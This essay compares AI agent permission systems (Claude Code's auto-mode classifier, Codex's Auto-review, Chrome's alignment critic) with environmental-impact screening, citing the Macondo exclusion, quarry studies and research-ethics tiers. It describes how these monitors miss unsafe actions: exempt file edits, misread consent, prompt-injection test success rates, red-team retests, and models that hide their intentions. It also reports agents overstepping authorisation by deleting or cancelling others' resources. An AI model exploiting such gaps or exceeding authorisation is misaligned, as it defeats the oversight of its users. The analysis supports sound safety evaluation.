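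The reviewer has more information than Claude Code's classifier. It sees the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their results, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to the feature. It can also look up missing facts, although it rarely does. It could therefore check where a job number came from. But what it reads could contain planted instructions or a misleading account from the main agent.

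The reviewer rates the risk of each request. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk requests if the policy allows them. High-risk requests also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical-risk requests.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
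| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Only three of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox interrupted somebody, whereas all of them would have without Auto-review. The 93% of actions that skipped review is close to the 95% of US environmental reviews that are exclusions, but neither figure is evidence that the exempt cases were harmless. Both depend on which cases somebody chose to exempt, and OpenAI's would change with the sandbox settings.

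When the reviewer refuses an action, the main agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. It must find a substantially safer method or ask the user. Codex stops working on the user's latest request after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

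Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

### Browser agents ask before certain steps

A browser agent can spend money or send a message with one click, and the user often can't undo these actions the way a programmer might undo an edit. Google's agent for Chrome therefore asks for confirmation before certain steps, even if nothing about them looks wrong.

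Chrome's agent first shows the user a plan. Once the user accepts it, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the critic receives only a description of the action and none of the web page's unfiltered content, so a malicious page can't influence it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the agent gets feedback and revises its plan. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

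Approval from the critic isn't always enough. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists steps that the agent should also confirm with the user, including sending messages, submitting forms, changing the user's data and opening sites with sensitive financial or health information. The agent needs permission before it signs in with a saved password. For some steps, such as completing a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account, it may ask the user to take over.

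An agent buying a T-shirt can compare shops and fill the basket alone, but it should stop at the payment page. Some stops are more dependable than others. According to Parker, Chrome checks sensitive sites against a fixed list, so a listed bank always triggers a confirmation. For purchases and messages, the agent will "try to pause", but this depends on the software recognising the step, and it might miss an unusual checkout page.

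Users of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, can approve each action, let an automatic check review actions, or skip approvals altogether. Anthropic also keeps a list of websites where every action needs the user's permission.

### Legal counterparts

Most of these devices have a counterpart in environmental law, with differences that affect how far the comparison holds.

| Agent systems | Environmental law | Main difference |
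|---|---|---|
| Allowlists, exempt project edits and Codex's sandbox | Categorical exclusions and lower size limits | US agencies compile evidence that a category is normally harmless. Users can add to an allowlist without any. |
| Context checks, such as the one for protected paths | Extraordinary circumstances | Officials can respond to any sign of unusual harm. The protected-path check covers only listed files and folders. |
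| Claude Code's classifier, Codex's reviewer and Chrome's critic | Case-by-case screening | Irish officials can require more information from a developer. Claude Code's classifier has to decide with what it receives. |
| Hard denies and payments that Chrome hands to the user | Projects that always need a full assessment | The law requires a study before the project goes ahead. A user can take over and carry out the action without studying it. |
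| A safer retry after a block | A mitigated finding | A mitigated finding depends on a promise that the company might break. Claude Code screens the new action before it runs. |

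## What goes wrong when a whole category is exempted?

Whoever exempts a category has to judge what its typical members are like, and that judgement can go out of date. The best-known example is the exemption of the Macondo oil well, which blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Claude Code's exemption for file edits had a similar weakness in a 2026 test.

### The Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded while its crew was closing off Macondo, an exploratory well that BP had drilled in 4,992 feet of water. Eleven workers died, and about 4.1 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf before the leak stopped in mid-July. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, had approved the well under categorical exclusions. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National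 Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) gives the fullest account of that approval.

MMS used two exclusions. One covered exploration plans (where, when and how a company will drill) in the central and western Gulf. The other covered drilling permits for any well that an approved plan already described. The Council dates the exclusions to 1981 and 1986. *The 2010 Oil Spill* (Alexander, 2011), a legal analysis for Congress, traces the one for exploration plans to guidelines from 1978.

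Deepwater drilling was fairly new when MMS settled the exclusion. By 2010, companies had drilled 3,754 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water, but only about 330 of those existed in 1986. Drilling also moved into much deeper water. According to an MMS report that Alexander cites, drilling in 3,000 to 5,000 feet of water began only in the late 1990s.

In May 2000, MMS published an assessment of deepwater drilling that described the danger quite well. It gave an average of seven blowouts for every 1,000 wells started. It warned that stopping one in deep water could take 60 to 120 days, because the company might have to find another rig and drill a relief well. Macondo leaked for nearly three months. The assessment also called for more research on the consequences of a deepwater blowout. But in its final decision, MMS called an undersea oil release "a very low-probability event" and concluded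 that none of the research was urgent enough to hold up drilling.

MMS completed two full impact statements in April 2007, one for the national leasing programme and one for a group of lease sales in the Gulf. In both, it concluded that oil from a deepwater spill would break down before reaching the shore and would have a "minimal" effect on the environment and wildlife. It relied partly on the record of spills in US waters since 1964, which did not include Ixtoc I, a Mexican well that blew out in 1979 and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months. MMS discussed Ixtoc when describing how oil harms wildlife, but excluded it from its estimates of how likely a spill was.

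The spills MMS studied were also small. Alexander points out that the agency put the chance of at least one spill above 10,000 barrels over 40 years at more than 99%, yet modelled the effects of a 4,600-barrel spill.

In October 2007, MMS assessed the lease sale that included BP's site and found no new significant impacts. BP bought the lease and submitted its exploration plan in early 2009. In the plan, BP estimated that a worst-case blowout could release 162,000 barrels a day, so a single day's leak would be 35 times the spill MMS had modelled. One MMS office compared this estimate with BP's statement that it could handle 300,000 barrels a day, but the agency's environmental documents included neither figure.

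The environmental reviewers checked the plan for effects on things like shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries. They wrote no analysis of a spill, because the earlier statements had covered spills, and they cleared the plan under the first exclusion. MMS then approved four drilling permits under the second exclusion. It approved the last two on the same day BP applied for them. The final approval came on 15 April 2010, five days before the explosion.

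### Why nobody studied the well itself

MMS came to apply the exclusion to drilling that the evidence behind it didn't cover. The exclusion made exceptions for untested deep water and unusual technology, but it set no maximum depth. As rigs moved into deeper water and used more complex equipment, MMS kept applying it and didn't need a new decision to do so.

Even a correct estimate of the average risk would have hidden the problem. MMS reported in 2007 that 21% of blowouts spilled any oil or synthetic drilling fluid. Combined with seven blowouts per 1,000 wells, that makes about one spill for every 680 wells. A category with that record is "normally" harmless by any reading of the word. But over 3,754 wells, the same rate would produce five or six spills, and a single very large one could do more damage than all the others put together. (The rate comes from wells at all depths, so it is only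 a rough guide to deepwater ones.)

MMS also let each level of review rely on another. Reusing an earlier study, which US environmental law calls tiering, is legitimate and avoids repetition. It works if the later review adds what the earlier one lacked. When opponents of Arctic drilling complained that a leasing study had ignored very large spills, federal judges replied that closer study could come later, once a company had a definite plan to drill. At Macondo, officials had such a plan but relied on the leasing studies. As Alexander observes, this reverses how staged review should work, because scrutiny fell as drilling came nearer.

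Safeguards also got lost between the levels. In the 2000 assessment, MMS proposed to evaluate some measures to prevent and contain spills. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, those measures did not appear in the 2007 statements, the lease terms for the sale or the exclusion reviews.

The law gave MMS 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, which left little time to fix these problems by studying the individual site. But the deadline cannot be the whole explanation. Alexander notes that MMS prepared environmental assessments under the same limit for exploration plans outside the central and western Gulf. The Council added that the agency might have some freedom to decide when an application was complete and the 30 days began.

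### Would a fuller review have helped?

Alexander concluded that MMS had apparently followed its own procedure, but noted that no court had examined whether the exclusion was lawful. The Act also doesn't require agencies to study the worst case. The Council, mindful of the lawsuits over the spill, did not try to judge whether MMS's environmental analyses were good enough. Its report is evidence of how the reviews fitted together, but much weaker evidence that any of them broke the law.

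Erik Milito of the American Petroleum Institute expected that restricting the exclusions would delay projects "with no clear return in environmental protection" (quoted in Snow, *DOI curbs use of CXs offshore in wake of CEQ report*). Milito represented the oil industry and had an interest in saying so, but his point is serious. An environmental assessment predicts what a project could do to its surroundings and does not include an inspection of the rig. Under the Act, MMS could have approved the well even if the assessment had predicted a disaster.

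A site-specific assessment would have been more likely to reduce the damage than to prevent the blowout. Officials would have had to compare BP's figure of 162,000 barrels a day with the 4,600 barrels in their own model, and to ask what would happen if the leak lasted the 60 to 120 days that MMS had estimated in 2000. They might then have demanded better preparation for a long leak, though there is no way to know.

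The government changed its practice within months. In June 2010 it began requiring companies' plans to describe a possible blowout and the worst-case leak. On 16 August it stopped using the exclusion for plans that involved a subsea blowout preventer, a seabed device meant to seal a well in an emergency. Officials expected to write an environmental assessment for each deepwater plan instead. They also asked Congress to extend the 30-day limit.

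In October 2010 the agency opened a review of all its offshore exclusions. According to BOEM, one of the two bureaus that replaced the agency, the review received 21 letters and 3,264 copies of another comment. BOEM also says its existing exclusions date from the 1980s, so the exclusions stayed on the list even though restrictions on their use came quickly.

### Auto mode's exemption for file edits

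Claude Code's auto mode skips review of most edits in the project folder because the user can inspect them later through version control. This is sensible for source code, but less so for a file that controls something outside the project, such as a list of running jobs, because a change to it may take effect before anyone inspects it.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on tasks where this difference matters. They wrote 128 prompts asking an agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart faulty services or clear out stored files. The prompts were deliberately ambiguous, and they varied in whether they named one target or described a group, gave a clear command or only a hint, and concerned test or live systems.

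For each prompt, the researchers listed in advance what the user had authorised the agent to touch. For example, only some of the jobs numbered in the 4800s would belong to the user. They ran every task in an isolated container with imitation tools. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and the researchers counted an action as unsafe if it affected anything not on the list.

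| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Needlessly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits exempt from review (93) | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| Actions the classifier saw (160) | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| All actions (253) | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The exempt edits made up 36.8% of all actions, and more than half of those edits were unsafe. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it used the file editor, which happened to be exempt. It was not trying to evade the classifier. The problem was worst when the agent was clearing out stored files. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the unsafe actions in that task, and 49 of the 78 misses were exempt edits.

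The exemption explains only part of the overall miss rate. The classifier examined and allowed 64 of the 115 unsafe actions that were missed. If it had also reviewed the 51 unsafe edits and missed 70.3% of them, the same rate as for other unsafe actions, the overall miss rate would have fallen from 81.0% to 70.3%.

Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier is better at detecting how broad an action is than whether the user authorised its particular target. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the prompt named a single target, compared with 77.6% when the prompt gave the loosest description of a group. The researchers warn that the mix of tasks accounts for part of this gap. But their explanation fits the classifier's design. The classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands, so it often can't identify whose job the agent is about to cancel.

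The classifier was stricter on live systems than on test systems, but not much more accurate. It missed 74.7% of unsafe actions, compared with 88.1% on test systems, while its rate of needless blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on and 29.7% with no checks.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. They warn against comparing their 81.0% with the 17% that Anthropic measured on its employees' real sessions. They tested one model, ran each prompt once, and used another model to judge the actions. A person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44, and reversing all six disputed ones would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

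The imitation systems probably inflated the harm from file edits as well, because some files in the test's project folder stood in for the systems themselves. Editing a local list of stored files would not normally delete those files from a real cloud service. But engineers often describe their servers and networks in files, and software then changes the live systems to match. An agent working on such a project gets the same exemption as one writing a website.

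An exemption that suits ordinary coding can fail when people start using the agent to run their infrastructure, even though the rule hasn't changed. This is the same kind of drift as in the Gulf.

Anthropic has since changed the system that Ji and colleagues tested. The classifier now normally runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and receives more context. Anthropic keeps protected paths out of the exemption, but these probably wouldn't include an ordinary data file that happened to control a cluster, because Claude Code would have no reason to recognise it as sensitive.

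### Exemptions that users write themselves

The allow rules that users write also create exempt categories. According to Anthropic's figures, by June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad.

It isn't clear whether those percentages refer to all users or only to those who had written a rule. If they refer to all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that was far too broad. If they refer only to users who had written a rule, about half of them did, which would be roughly a quarter of all users. Either way, the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

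Even a careful person can end up exempting a whole category of actions. Suppose the agent runs a dozen short, harmless Python scripts in an afternoon, and Claude Code asks for approval each time, so the user allows all Python scripts. The user's evidence is a dozen scripts that summarised data, but the rule covers every script the agent will ever write, including one that deletes the data. The user has defined the category by the tool, which has very little to do with the harm an action can cause.

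Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules only while it is running, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. It can also suspend only the rules it recognises. Anthropic calls its list of dangerous rules a best effort and says any such list will be incomplete.

Some tools now help users clean up their permission rules. Claude Code's setup command for auto mode offers to remove rules that auto mode ignores or that approve destructive commands, according to Anthropic. Apache Magpie includes a program that compares the rules in a settings file with lists of forbidden and recommended entries, and reports an error if it finds a forbidden one. Such an audit can catch a rule that allows all Python commands, but it can't determine whether a narrower rule still suits the project, which depends on what the user's commands now do.

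### Overrides, reviews and expiry dates

Environmental regimes have three main ways to stop an exemption from staying in force after the evidence for it no longer holds. They can set conditions that override it, require officials to justify it again from time to time, or give it an end date.

The Macondo exclusion already had override conditions. It didn't apply to plans in "relatively untested deepwater" or to those using "new or unusual technology", and a separate list of exceptions included highly uncertain environmental effects. Any of these might have sent BP's plan to a fuller review. But the wording left a lot to judgement, and MMS's definition of deepwater had varied over the years. In their records, the officials discussed two possible exceptions, for archaeological remains and for seabed communities that live on chemicals instead of sunlight. Alexander found no explicit reference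 to any others.

So an override helps only if somebody has to check it and can tell when it applies. The August 2010 restriction was easier to apply, because an official could tell from reading a plan whether it involved a subsea blowout preventer. The protected paths in Claude Code are similarly easy to apply, because software can compare a file's location with a list. But a precise condition catches only what whoever wrote it foresaw. Catching surprises also requires some vaguer conditions, and people with enough time to think about them.

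Periodic review deals with slower changes, where no single project looks unusual. Snow reported that in February 2010, two months before the blowout, the Council had proposed to review periodically how agencies used their exclusions. A review of the Gulf exclusion in 2000 could have started from that year's assessment, in which MMS's own staff called for further investigation to fully evaluate the consequences of a deepwater blowout. Reviewers would have needed to check whether the wells covered at that time still resembled the ones that had justified the exclusion.

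Besides reviewing exclusions on a schedule, an agency could reopen one when projects exceed the greatest depth, size or number in its original evidence. For agents, a company could re-examine an exemption whenever it releases a more capable model or customers start using the product for a new kind of work. Ji and colleagues in effect carried out such a review when they took an exemption designed for writing code and stress-tested it on system administration.

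Reviews are easy to postpone, though, because the exemption stays in force until somebody finishes one. With an expiry date, the exemption ends unless somebody renews it. The agreements that let US states approve exempt highway projects last at most five years and end unless the state and the federal government sign a new one. An ordinary categorical exclusion has no such limit, so somebody has to make the case for removing it.

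The objection to expiry dates is that they create work, mostly renewing exemptions that were fine. Officials with hundreds of renewals may approve them all without reading them, and then the expiry date achieves nothing. It makes sense to reserve short terms for categories where the activity is changing quickly or a single mistake would do serious harm.

User-made rules are good candidates for expiry, because renewing one takes little effort. A rule that allows Python could expire when the project it was made for ends. The agent's next Python script would then bring up a prompt, and the user could decide whether to renew the rule with a current example in front of them.

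## How often does case-by-case screening choose the wrong tier?

Case-by-case screening avoids the main danger of an exempt category, which is that nobody looks at the proposals in it. But officials and classifiers still misjudge some cases, and it is hard to find out how often.

Needless reviews are much easier to count than missed cases. When officials order a full assessment for a quarry that would have done little harm, the developer pays for a study that shows this. Nobody studies a harmful quarry that officials exempt, so people may never connect the damage with the exemption. Even someone who visited every quarry afterwards would have to decide how much damage counts as "significant", which the law leaves largely to judgement.

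Some researchers have tried to get around the problem by measuring one kind of harm across many projects, others by comparing how different authorities treat similar projects, and others by reassessing old decisions.

### Land lost in Trentino

In *Land take and the effectiveness of project screening in Environmental Impact Assessment* (2017), Geneletti, Biasiolli and Morrison-Saunders studied 217 quarries, roads, ski areas and small urban developments that entered the assessment system in Trentino, a mountainous region of northern Italy, between 2001 and 2015. They calculated each project's land take, meaning the farmland, forest and other natural land lost to it. As far as they knew, nobody had tested screening before by independently calculating the projects' effects.

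Of the projects, 89 met a threshold that sent them straight to full assessment. Officials gave each of the other 128 a light review, using a short report on the project, its site and its likely effects. They had 45 days for each decision, rarely had new survey data, and didn't formally consult the public. They sent 18 projects on to full assessment and required no further review for the other 110.

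| | Sent on | Average land take | Released | Average land take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski areas | 7 | 32.3 hectares | 30 | 5.2 hectares |
| Small urban developments | 6 | 10.4 hectares | 31 | 2.6 hectares |
| Quarries | 4 | 2.5 hectares | 36 | 8.9 hectares |
| Roads | 1 | 2.6 hectares | 13 | 7.5 hectares |

Officials sorted the ski areas well, since the ones they sent on for full review took up about six times as much land as the ones they released. They did nearly as well with small urban developments. But the quarries they released took up about 3.5 times as much land, on average, as the ones they sent on.

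The quarry result rests on only four projects, though, and a single 30-hectare quarry among them would have reversed it. Geneletti and colleagues also point out that officials may have sent those four on because of risks to health or water. If so, the officials may have chosen correctly, even though a measure of land wouldn't show it.

The study reports that projects without a full assessment caused 40.8% of all the land take. The areas in its table give a lower share, 656 of 2,086 hectares, or 31%. Without the ski areas, the share is about 41%. On either figure, projects that had only a light review caused a large part of the land take.

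Neither percentage is an error rate. A hundred and ten modest projects can together take a lot of land even if officials screened every one correctly, and projects that get a full assessment take land too.

The study has other limits. Geneletti and colleagues laid the projects' outlines, which they got from the region's assessment office, over a land-cover map from 2000, so their figures describe the land each project would cover, not damage observed on site. A hectare of poor pasture counts the same as a hectare of good pasture. The data also exclude projects small enough to be exempt from screening.

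### Similar projects, different authorities

Looking for mistakes doesn't require measuring harm. If two authorities are trying to apply the same standard to the same project in similar surroundings, but put it in different tiers, at least one of them is wrong.

In a study in south-eastern Brazil, researchers took four real projects that the state of Minas Gerais had licensed: a hydroelectric plant, a granite mine, a sewage works and a petrol station. They then invented near-identical projects in three neighbouring states, filled in the licence applications, and interviewed agency staff to confirm what the decisions would probably be.

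Only the hydroelectric plant would have faced much the same requirements in every state, including a comprehensive study. Minas Gerais had authorised the granite mine one day after the application, for a fee of less than $400 and without an impact study. But in the state of Rio de Janeiro, a similar mine would probably have needed a comprehensive study, at least one public hearing and a fee of $28,841, and the process might have taken years. The petrol station had also got its authorisation in a day, based on the developer's declaration that it met the rules, but two of the other states would probably have asked for simplified studies.

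The disagreement between the four states is weak evidence against official discretion, because officials had little of it. The states rely mainly on lists and size limits, and only São Paulo often uses case-by-case screening, for large projects. They disagreed because they had written different rules. One measured a mine by its yearly output, for example, and another by the area of its reserves. As with Europe's limits for car parks, neighbouring governments that use numerical rules can still disagree widely.

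It is also unclear which state was wrong, if any. The researchers thought the differences came more from political choices than from geography. Minas Gerais has Brazil's largest mining reserves and may have decided to make mining easy. The exercise covered only four projects, which the researchers chose arbitrarily, so it can show that large disagreements occur but not how common they are.

Planning authorities in England and Wales rely on judgement. Wood and Becker (2005), in *Discretionary Judgement in Local Planning Authority Decision Making*, surveyed them about how they had screened projects since new rules took effect in March 1999. The survey went by post to every authority, according to the archive record of the data (Becker and Wood, 2004, *Screening and Scoping in Environmental Impact Assessment, 1999-2002*). It also covered environmental consultants and the public bodies that authorities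 have to consult.

Wood and Becker classed the authorities' approaches as precautionary, moderate or minimalist, according to the share of screening decisions that led to an assessment. These classes can't show which authorities chose the right tier, because an authority that orders many assessments may be cautious or may just receive bigger projects.

Sometimes officials choose the wrong tier because they don't know they are supposed to screen. Slater, a planner at the property consultancy Savills, interviewed nine authorities in south-east England about a 2006 court ruling. Under the ruling, when a developer with outline permission submitted detailed plans, the authority should consider whether those plans needed an assessment. Only one of the nine had ever done so, and several had not heard of the requirement. One district council was still following legal advice that predated the ruling.

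Slater found a similar gap after a 2009 ruling on changes to existing projects. County councils knew they had to consider the whole project as modified, but several district councils were not fully doing this and had sometimes failed to screen applications. The districts thought these projects were unlikely to have done significant harm, which may be right, but they had little basis for saying so without screening them.

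### Grading research protocols again

Research ethics is a cleaner test because the rules for choosing a tier are more explicit. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board examines research on people before it starts. Riskier studies go before the full board. Many low-risk ones get an expedited review by one or a few members, and some are exempt. A federal policy, the Common Rule, sets these tiers, and the government publishes charts for choosing a study's tier.

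In *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020) applied those charts to 313 protocols (written study plans) from the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

| Tier the protocol received | Protocols | Agreement with the charts |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | 97.8% |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% |

The full board is the highest tier, so a disagreement about a protocol sent there can only mean too much review, which happened in about 2% of cases. Mistakes were more common among the exempt protocols, where ten of the 60 (16.7%) should have had a review, four of them by the full board. With only 60 protocols, the true share could be between about 9% and 28%.

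Mistakes plausibly collect in the exempt tier because nobody else reads an exempt protocol, whereas board members may notice when a protocol sent to them belongs in another tier. Hall and colleagues concluded that exempt protocols need more scrutiny. However, their test measures agreement with the rules, and a study can break the rules without hurting anybody.

Routine audits can miss nearly all mistakes of this kind. Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, compiled audits from more than 100 Veterans Affairs research centres between 2016 and 2024. Across more than 31,000 protocol audits, auditors recorded only one study that went ahead without the board approval it needed. That is hard to reconcile with ten in a sample of 60, unless the auditors accepted most exemptions without question or rarely looked at exempt studies. Tsan also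 worked on the study by Hall and colleagues, so the two results don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

The question matters more now because the exempt tier has grown. Changes to the Common Rule that took effect in January 2019 added exempt categories, and the exempt share of Veterans Affairs protocols rose from 6% in 2016 to 22% in 2024. If one in six were still in the wrong tier, about 530 of the 3,170 exempt protocols in 2024 should have had a review. The actual number may be lower because the new rules exempt some studies that the old ones didn't.

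Over the same period, the share of required consent forms that were missing or unsigned rose from 0.03% to 0.12%, and missing privacy authorisations rose from 0.56% to 0.85%. Serious unexpected harm from research showed no clear trend. Tsan concludes that the new rules weakened protection, but the evidence for this is limited because there was no comparison group, both rates peaked in 2021 during the pandemic, and the figures don't separate exempt studies from the rest.

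### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode on three sets of actions. The last column shows 95% confidence intervals.

| Test set | Actions | Error | Rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | Needlessly blocked | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Missed | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Missed | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

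Anthropic could measure needless blocks precisely because harmless actions are plentiful. Dangerous actions are scarce, and the 17% miss rate is based on only 52 of them. Estimating that rate to within three percentage points would take about 600, and even that sample would leave out harm that nobody noticed.

Anthropic generated the synthetic leaks, which made them easier to collect. They included sending sensitive data to a website, pushing code to an untrusted repository and hiding passwords in a web address, and many were disguised. The classifier caught a larger share of these leaks than of the real overreaching actions. One likely reason is that sending a password to a stranger is wrong almost regardless of what the user asked for, so classifying it correctly seldom depends on the user's intent.

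A miss rate therefore depends heavily on which dangerous actions the tester picks. In a later test with 1,053 planted dangerous commands, Anthropic found that auto mode missed 11%, far fewer than human reviewers did. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, which used deliberately ambiguous prompts, auto mode missed 81%. None of these figures can be taken as the miss rate in ordinary use, because nobody knows what mixture of dangerous actions agents attempt there.

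The number of blocks in ordinary use doesn't show how often screening is wrong either. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions between mid-May and early August 2026 included a block, which Anthropic offers as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But mistaken blocks alone could produce a similar figure. If the classifier needlessly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session in which it reviews 25 of them has nearly a 10% chance of at least one needless block.

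Less evidence is available on other companies' agents. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19% of attacks succeeded with unrestricted access and 5.8% with Auto-review on. However, a competitor paid for the test, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but this result is weak evidence about the classifier because only about 0.1% succeeded without any permission checks.

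### Mistaking consent

Anthropic examined the classifier's misses and found that in most of them the classifier had identified the dangerous action, such as deleting something or force-pushing over a colleague's work, but had wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), which sounds a little like permission for a force push but doesn't authorise one. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action. The evidence for this pattern is thin, since 17% of 52 is only nine misses, and "most" could mean five if Anthropic examined no others.

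Other results support the same conclusion, though. The version of the classifier that never saw the user's messages had the lowest miss rate, perhaps because it had no messages to misread. Most of the full system's misses also came from the slower stage. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, so it must have flagged about six in ten of the ones the full system missed, and the slower stage then let them through. For the synthetic leaks, the proportion was about two in three. When a model has time to reason about an action, it may also find an excuse to allow it.

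Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version did more harm than good. A stricter reading of consent would presumably block more actions that users had actually requested.

### The Apollo retest

Missing facts have proved easier to fix. In 2026 Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, threats to safety and many other kinds of failure. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that worked and suggested ways to stop them.

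Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version of auto mode on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

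The second set is more convincing evidence because Anthropic couldn't have tailored the changes to it. If the old classifier had missed 12% of that set too, the new one would have missed just under 8%. Anthropic warns that the 7% figure doesn't represent real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would attempt unprompted. Its announcement also gives no figure for how many harmless actions the new version blocks, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from telling harmful actions from harmless ones more accurately and how much from blocking more actions.

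### Which errors the fields share

The 16.7% for exempt research protocols and auto mode's 17% measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that ethics offices and classifiers are equally fallible. Hall and colleagues measured how many of the protocols that had skipped review needed it, while Anthropic measured how many dangerous actions got through.

We can estimate both rates for each field. For auto mode, we assume that one action in 1,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example of 100,000 actions.

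| | Cases needing review that got through | Cases let through that needed review |
|---|---|---|
| Research protocols | About 4% | 16.7% |
| Auto mode | 17% | About 0.02% |

The 4% is only a rough guide because it depends on how many protocols of each tier Hall and colleagues happened to include. Still, the matching percentages are misleading. Auto mode looks much worse in the table's first column and far better in the second, mainly because harmful actions are rare in the assumed stream, while most of the protocols in the sample needed some review.

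The causes of error are more useful to compare. Some mistakes happen because the reviewer lacks a relevant fact. Geneletti and colleagues recommend that the short reports in Trentino state how much land each project would take, so that officials don't have to guess. Similarly, Anthropic gave the classifier information about whether a repository was public. In both fields, somebody can often look up the missing fact easily before the decision.

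Misread consent is mostly a problem for agents. An agent can find out what a user meant by a few casual words by asking, which interrupts the user, but not by gathering more facts about the repository.

Other mistakes happen because nobody screens the case, as with the English councils that didn't know they had to screen detailed plans. Similarly, some of an agent's file edits skip auto mode's classifier, so a better classifier can't catch the harmful ones. To learn how many unreviewed actions do harm, somebody would have to check a random sample of them.

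## Do applicants split projects to escape review?

Officials can screen every application correctly and still miss a harmful project, because the applicant decides what goes into each application. Suppose a developer wants to build 600 homes on a farm in Ireland, where any scheme of more than 500 needs a full assessment. The developer could apply for three schemes of 200 homes, cut the scheme to 499, or build 450 now and ask for another 150 in a few years.

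Splitting the scheme into three parts changes only the paperwork, since the developer still builds the same 600 homes. Shrinking it to 499 means 101 fewer homes, less traffic and perhaps less farmland lost. Staging it is harder to judge, because the developer may have planned all 600 from the start or may not yet know whether the last 150 will sell.

### Splitting and staging

In *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, Enríquez de Salamanca (2016) reviewed research, laws, court cases and practice, mainly in Spain, and concluded that splitting is much more common than people generally accept. It would be hard to say how common it is, because a successful split looks like several ordinary applications.

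Court judgments are the best record of project splitting. *Examining 'Salami-Slicing' in Environmental Impact Assessment*, a master's thesis (Ghirxi, 2023), lists 24 judgments collected by Enríquez de Salamanca, 19 from Spanish courts and five from the EU's Court of Justice. Half of the 24 concern wind farms. Judges accepted the division in about half of the Spanish cases, so the list records disputes more than proven evasion. It also leaves out any split that nobody challenged.

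The parts can be alike, such as successive lengths of one road, or different, such as a wind farm and the power line that serves it. Ghirxi also describes four methods that the European Commission identified in 2009:

- dividing a project between neighbouring plots
- dividing it between developers, who are usually closely related
- starting below the limit and extending later
- breaking one large modification into several small ones

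Maltese newspapers reported a case that seems to combine the first two. A complex of 165 flats in the village of Qala went to the planners as four applications from different people, all linked to the developer, while online advertising promoted it as a single project. The first three applications received permits.

Applicants also split projects for reasons other than avoiding assessment. Spanish judges accepted that the government had divided one motorway because of the budget and the order of the works. They also accepted that the terrain explained why one group of wind farms had separate access roads and power lines. Plans also change, so a developer can end up with a split project unintentionally. In a case about a power substation, Spain's Supreme Court said the most important question was whether a division was artificial, to avoid legal conditions, or part of progressive planning.

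Judges can't see a developer's intentions, so they look for physical signs. In one Spanish case, several groups of turbines shared a transformer station, and the court treated them as a single wind farm. In another, each of three wind farms had its own access road and power line, and the court treated them as separate.

### Shrinking to fit

Ghirxi describes a study of 98 screenings in Denmark, where developers had changed about 45% of the projects before or during screening. Most of the changed projects were livestock farms. Some became smaller, while others moved or switched to different machinery. If a farmer moves a pig shed away from a stream to avoid an assessment, screening has still protected the stream.

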